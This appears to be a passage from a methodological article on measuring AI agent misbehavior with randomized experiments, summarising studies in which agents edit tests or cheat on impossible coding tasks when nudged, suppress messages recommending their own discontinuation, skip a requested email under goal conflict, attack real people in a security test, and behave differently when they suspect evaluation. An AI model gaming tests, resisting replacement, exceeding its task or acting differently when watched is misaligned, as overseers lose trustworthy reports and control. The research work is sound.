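Let $H_t$ be the history just before the choice at point $t$. Let $Y_t(a;\pi)$ be the outcome if we set the choice to $a$ (1 for an intervention, 0 for none) and a rule $\pi$ makes all later choices. (This $\pi$ decides when to intervene and is not the agent policy.) The effect of one intervention, which statisticians call a blip, is

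$$b(h;\pi)=E[Y_t(1;\pi)-Y_t(0;\pi)\mid H_t=h]$$

Its size depends on the rule for later choices. The two-step agent from earlier illustrates this. It misbehaved in 1% of sessions with no refusals, 2% with a refusal only at step 2, 3% with one only at step 1, and 12% with both. If refusals are the intervention, the three quantities that Sawarni and colleagues estimate are:

| Quantity | What it measures | Example, in percentage points |
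|---|---|---|
| Blip with randomized continuation | The effect of intervening now if coin tosses decide the later interventions | Refusal at step 1: 7.5 − 1.5 = 6 |
| Blip with no-treatment continuation | The effect of intervening now if no interventions follow | Refusal at step 1: 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Policy gain | The effect of following a rule for the whole session instead of never intervening | Always refusing: 12 − 1 = 11 |

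For a group of points, such as all proposed database writes, the blips are averaged over the points that the randomized sessions reached. Summing these averages doesn't give the gain from a policy. For example, a refusal at step 1 adds 2 points. A refusal at step 2 adds 9 points if the agent also refused at step 1 and 1 point if it didn't, which averages to 5 when coin tosses decide the refusals. The averages sum to 7 points, but always refusing adds 2 + 9 = 11.

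### Subtracting the effects of later interventions

The blip with randomized continuation is the easiest to estimate, because later choices in the data are already randomized. Sawarni and colleagues use the same kind of doubly robust estimator described earlier for two denials. Since they know the assignment probabilities, poor outcome predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

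The other two quantities concern rules that few of the recorded sessions followed. For these, Sawarni and colleagues use structural nested mean models, another of James Robins's inventions. Such a model describes only how much each intervention adds to the average outcome, given the history, and leaves the rest of the session unmodeled. A procedure called g-estimation finds these additions by working backward. For the two-step agent, it would go as follows:

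1. At step 2, compare refused and unrefused sessions with the same history. The refusal adds 1 point or 9 points, depending on what happened at step 1.
2. Subtract that amount from the outcome of every session with a refusal at step 2. This gives, on average, the misbehavior rate without the later refusal. The rate falls from 7.5% to 3% in sessions with a refusal at step 1, and from 1.5% to 1% in the others.
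3. Compare these corrected rates. The difference is the 2-point blip with no-treatment continuation.

To evaluate a rule that sometimes intervenes, the analyst adds a blip wherever the rule would have intervened but the coin toss led to no intervention, and subtracts one wherever the coin toss led to an intervention the rule would not have made. The analyst must calculate each blip assuming that the same rule is followed afterwards. For "always refuse", these adjustments raise the average rate from 4.5% under coin tosses to the correct 12%.

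Two yes-or-no choices give only a few histories, so we can calculate a separate blip for each. A real experiment has too many histories for that, so the analyst has to assume a formula for the blip, usually a weighted sum of features of the history. If the formula is wrong, estimates of the last two quantities can be wrong even though the coin was fair. The formula can always represent no effect, with every coefficient set to zero, so the method avoids the g-null paradox.

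### Notes that encourage cheating

In one experiment, Sawarni and colleagues randomized a risky state and measured rule violations, which comes close to addressing the central question about agent logs. They used ImpossibleBench, a set of coding problems in which some versions have tests that contradict one another, so no program can pass them all without cheating.

The agent, built on the model Qwen3.5 Flash, had up to six attempts at each problem. Its instructions prohibited editing the tests but allowed it to stop and report that they were inconsistent. After each of the first five failures, a coin toss determined whether the test results came with a neutral note or with one encouraging the agent to break the rules. Some adversarial notes were fixed texts saying the agent could change the tests, while a language model wrote others to fit the agent's code and latest results. The instructions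 also stated that notes could not override them.

Sawarni and colleagues ran 103 problems six times with the original tests and six times with contradictory ones. They analyzed 1,218 of the 1,236 sessions, since 18 had no recorded outcome. A session counted as a violation if the agent edited a test or passed the contradictory check. Adversarial notes raised the violation rate by these amounts:

| When the note arrived | Increase, in percentage points | 95% interval |
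|---|---|---|
| After the first failure | 3.3 | 0.6 to 6.1 |
| After the fifth failure, with one attempt left | 9.4 | 2.9 to 15.9 |
| When under half of the tests passed | 0.3 | −1.7 to 2.2 |
| When at least 80% of the tests passed, but not all | 5.7 | 2.3 to 9.2 |

This is strong evidence that the notes caused violations in some of these states, since chance decided which sessions received one. It is weaker evidence about why the effect varied, because the coin did not assign the number of attempts left. Sessions that reached the fifth failure had not yet ended in success, a reported problem or a violation, so they probably involved harder or impossible problems. The larger effect may come from those problems rather than from having only one attempt left. The intervals for the first and fifth failures also overlap. If we treat the two estimates as independent, the difference of 6.1 points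 has an interval of about −1 to 13.

The difference by test results is statistically clearer, at 5.4 points with an interval of about 1.4 to 9.4 on the same basis. When a problem has contradictory tests, a good program can pass nearly all of them and then get stuck, so this group probably includes many sessions in which cheating was the only way to finish. The relevant feature may therefore be the contradiction rather than how close the agent was to finishing.

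One group in the study, agents that have already received an adversarial note, shows how a blip can differ from a policy gain. Another note may affect these agents. But a rule that sends notes only to them never sends a first note, so its policy gain is zero by definition.

### Checking the model against direct runs

Sawarni and colleagues tested their structural model in a different setting, τ-bench Retail, where an agent handles orders for a simulated shop. In the intervention, a stronger model reviewed a tool call the agent had proposed and could approve it, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. The outcome was whether the task succeeded.

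They collected 2,280 sessions with random reviews and used the structural model to predict the gain from nine rules, such as reviewing every request for order details. To estimate the gain directly, they then ran an agent based on GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, under each rule for 456 new sessions. Both methods gave a positive estimate for all nine rules, and each pair of intervals overlapped. The direct estimate fell inside the model's interval for eight of the nine rules. If the two methods were about equally precise, we would expect seven or eight, because the direct estimates also contain random error.

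This is encouraging because testing the nine rules directly took 4,104 runs, while the model used one set of 2,280 runs for all nine. But the comparison only tests how well the model predicts the benefits of reviews, and wide intervals could overlap even if the model were somewhat wrong. ImpossibleBench had no such check, so its structural estimates, unlike its estimates with randomized continuation, still depend on an untested formula.

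Step-level randomization also makes it easy to estimate effects in many groups at once. In ToolSandbox, a simulated phone with 33 tools, reviewing calls that involved time or calculations raised the agent's score by 1.8 points on average (−0.2 to 3.8). For one tool in that group, which constructs timestamps, the increase was 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). A group average can obscure a tool whose calls are worth reviewing. But the experiment covered 49 groups, so about two or three intervals would exclude zero by chance even if reviews never had any effect. Sawarni and colleagues recommend a separate trial to confirm any promising result.

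They also point out that a harness can easily recognize a tool call or a failed test, but would need a judge to notice some risky states, such as an angry user, while the session is running. Someone would have to validate that judge before using it to trigger randomization.

### Twelve changes to the environment

Randomization can instead happen once, before the session begins. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, varied 12 features of the environment this way. The researchers built 11 test environments, tested 23 language models and collected 628,653 samples. In one environment, an assistant chose which workplace messages a chief executive should see, and could suppress one that recommended discontinuing the assistant.

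They called six of the factors strategic, because theories of goal-directed AI imply that they should matter to a system pursuing its own ends:

- whether the model had a stated goal
- whether that goal conflicted with what people wanted
- whether the model faced a threat such as replacement
- whether people would review its actions
- whether misbehaving would achieve anything
- whether its reasoning was supposedly private

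The other six factors were instructions against misaligned behavior, instructions about independence, instructions about how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the label on the model's reasoning section. Each factor's value was drawn independently of the others, so threats, for example, were no more common in sessions with a goal conflict than in sessions without one.

The researchers measured effects as changes in odds. By this measure, a rise from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%, because both roughly double the odds. They studied changes instead of overall rates mainly because changes help to separate competing explanations. For example, a model that resists being shut down may be protecting itself, or it may do almost anything when placed in a carefully built scenario. Comparing its behavior with and without a threat helps to distinguish these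 explanations.

To compare the two groups of factors, they measured how much each improved the statistical model's fit to the data. If strategic factors alone improve it by $A'$, non-strategic factors alone by $B'$ and all twelve by $C'$, the strategic share is

$$\frac{A'-B'+C'}{2C'}$$

This averages the contribution of strategic factors when they enter the model first, $A'$, and last, $C'-B'$. It is the same averaging over orders that split the gap between agents A and B. The strategic share was slightly over half, and between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data. It showed no clear trend as models became more capable.

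The shares depend on which twelve factors the researchers chose and how prominently each one appeared, so the equal split does not mean that half of real misbehavior is strategic. A goal conflict often took up several paragraphs, while information about whether misbehavior would work was subtler and had little effect. All twelve factors are part of what the model reads, and each effect measures how the model's policy responds, so the split does not separate environment from policy either.

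The individual effects are more useful to an operator. Stated goals, goal conflicts, instructions against misalignment and instructions about independence mattered most. When a stated goal or goal conflict clearly affected a particular model in a particular environment, it increased misbehavior in 92% of cases. Some of that behavior was mild, though. When there was a goal conflict, newer Claude models often failed to send an urgent email the user had requested. In the transcripts, they often asked the user for clarification first, which could be reasonable caution.

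### Tests built to produce misbehavior

The first versions of these environments typically produced no misbehavior, so Järviniemi and colleagues rewrote them until some appeared. Rewriting can create false effects through circular analysis, in which researchers use the same result both to design a test and to draw a conclusion from it.

Suppose threats have no effect, but one scenario text in twenty provokes misbehavior because of its exact wording. A researcher keeps rewriting a scenario that contains a threat until the model misbehaves, then deletes the threat to see whether it was the cause. Deleting it creates a new text, which has a nineteen in twenty chance of producing no misbehavior, so the threat will usually look like the cause.

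Järviniemi and colleagues therefore tested each rewrite on random combinations of the twelve factors instead of the combination they expected to be worst. They also picked the models for these trials at random, so that the environments would not suit any one model. They registered their research questions and methods in advance.

These precautions make the comparisons between factors more credible, but the researchers still altered the environments to produce misbehavior. Järviniemi and colleagues say it is unclear how well the results apply to more natural settings. They also found it hard to design environments in which all twelve factors could vary sensibly. Several of the eleven environments are variations on the same scenario, and seven lack at least one factor.

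### Models that suspect a test

A model's awareness of being tested is a problem for experiments as well as for replays. In 96% of episodes in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. That figure doesn't measure how often the model believed it was being evaluated or acted on the possibility. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that test awareness in Chinese models rose within a few months from almost nothing to near the level of American ones.

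There is less evidence on how awareness changes behavior. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses an audit in which a judge found that test awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts. Cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether awareness made those choices better or worse. AISI found that two other Claude models did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research, but could not rule out that knowing about the test had changed their behavior.

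Suspicion that a situation is fake can also accompany worse behavior. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines a security test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. A model's stated belief that a situation is fake is therefore not enough reason to dismiss its misbehavior.

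Test awareness can distort even a perfectly randomized comparison. Suppose that a goal conflict raises misbehavior from 2% to 6% when a model doesn't suspect a test, and that the model never misbehaves when it does. In the experiment, it suspects a test in 40% of sessions without a conflict and 57% of sessions with one. The measured misbehavior rates would then be 1.2% and 2.6%, a difference of 1.4 points instead of 4, and the odds would rise by a factor of 2.2 instead of 3.1. Comparing relative rates doesn't remove the problem, because the conflict changes how often the model suspects a test.

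The example's assumption about suspicion is realistic. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues found that a goal conflict multiplied the odds of Claude 4.5 models mentioning a test by up to about two.

### The dispute over logs and experiments

Sawarni and colleagues argue that recorded benchmark runs can suggest where to intervene but "cannot by themselves identify the causal effects" of intervening. Jiang and Colditz, who ran the cohort study of 200 agents, argue that controlled tests alone cannot establish which behaviors occur in ordinary work, how often they occur, or what would prevent them.

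Both claims are sound as stated, because each is limited to what one kind of evidence cannot do alone. Estimates from logs still depend on exchangeability. In an experiment, the researchers choose which states the agent encounters, so the results can't show how common those states are elsewhere. Experiments are therefore better for measuring tendency, but deployment logs are needed to measure state exposure.

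Estimating how much misbehavior is avoidable requires both the size of the effect and how often the condition occurs in deployment. If one deployment session in 1,000 contained an adversarial note with one attempt left, and the 9.4-point effect applied there, such notes would cause about 9 violations per 100,000 sessions. At one session in ten, they would cause about 940. The ImpossibleBench experiment can't be used to determine which figure is closer to the truth.

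Jiang and Colditz also object that an agent instructed to be curious "demonstrates its obedience, not necessarily its curiosity". This is a good reason not to assign an agent's own behavior, but it has less force against randomizing the environment, since an operator can assign a denial without telling the agent how to respond. An experiment could test their suggestion that preventing curiosity would reduce probing. Leaving the unneeded files out of the task folder in a random half of tasks would give the agent fewer opportunities for curiosity without telling it whether to be curious.

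Jiang and Colditz observed their own agents working through a fixed list of tasks in a sandbox, and they say that the findings do not show how deployed agents behave. A study can therefore observe behavior without assigning it and still not observe ordinary work. Agents' awareness of being tested strengthens the case for studying deployment, but it doesn't make confounded logs easier to interpret. This suggests randomizing what agents encounter during deployment, wherever that is safe.

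### Harmless variations in deployment

An operator shouldn't send adversarial notes to agents doing real work, or grant dangerous permissions at random, but some variations cause little disruption. When an agent requests access that the operator would approve anyway, the system could randomly either approve it immediately or reply that approval is pending and the agent should try again in a minute. If the system already sends this message at busy times, the log also contains natural examples of delayed approval.

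A combined study could use both kinds of example:

1. Define the eligible point as the first such request in each session, and the outcome as any later violation.
2. Randomly choose 10% of sessions in which a fair coin decides whether the message appears. In the other 90%, leave the decision to the usual system. After that first request, run both groups in the usual way, so that the two estimates have the same continuation.
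3. Use the same wording and the same delay in both groups. Keep the assignment out of the agent's context and hide it from whoever scores the violations.
4. Estimate the effect from the 90% by weighting and g-computation, before looking at the results from the coin group.
5. Compare that estimate with the randomized one, and calculate an interval for the difference.

Suppose hard tasks produce bursts of requests, which trigger the message. As in the earlier example, the message appears in 80% of hard sessions and 20% of easy ones. The agent misbehaves in 10% of hard sessions and 2% of easy ones, with or without the message. The log contains a difficulty label that is right 90% of the time:

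| | Violations with the message | Violations without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual system, no adjustment | 8.4% | 3.6% | 4.8 points |
| Usual system, adjusted for the label | 7.1% | 4.9% | 2.2 points |
| Coin toss | 6.0% | 6.0% | 0 points |

Adjustment removes about half of the bias, and the analyst can measure the rest only by comparing the adjusted estimate with the coin group's result. In a study of 100,000 sessions, the coin group would have about 5,000 sessions on each side and a margin of error of 0.9 points, which is small enough to detect the remaining bias. The analyst could then look for a better measure of difficulty, but would need new randomized sessions to test the improved analysis. Otherwise, the analyst could keep changing the adjustment until it happened to match the original coin group's result.

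A match is informative only if the unadjusted comparison was wrong. If the message also appeared more or less at random in the usual system, almost any analysis would pass. Even an informative match mainly supports using the same adjustment for similar states. For example, the logs may record the causes of a pending approval well but not the causes of a user's anger.

The check requires many sessions when the outcome is rare. Detecting a rise in violations from 0.1% to 0.2% with 80% probability takes about 23,500 sessions in each group. An operator could also compare the two estimates for a more common outcome, such as attempts to find another route, although agreement there would not guarantee agreement for violations. If sessions share memory, the operator should randomize by customer or team instead of by session.

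The same variation can help with tests that are too dangerous to run in deployment. The operator can also randomize the pending message in the sandbox and compare its effect there with its effect in real work. A large difference would suggest that the sandbox changes how the agent responds, either because the agent suspects a test or because the tasks are different. If the effects are similar, the operator has better grounds for relying on sandbox tests of adversarial notes, though still no direct evidence of what those notes would do in deployment.
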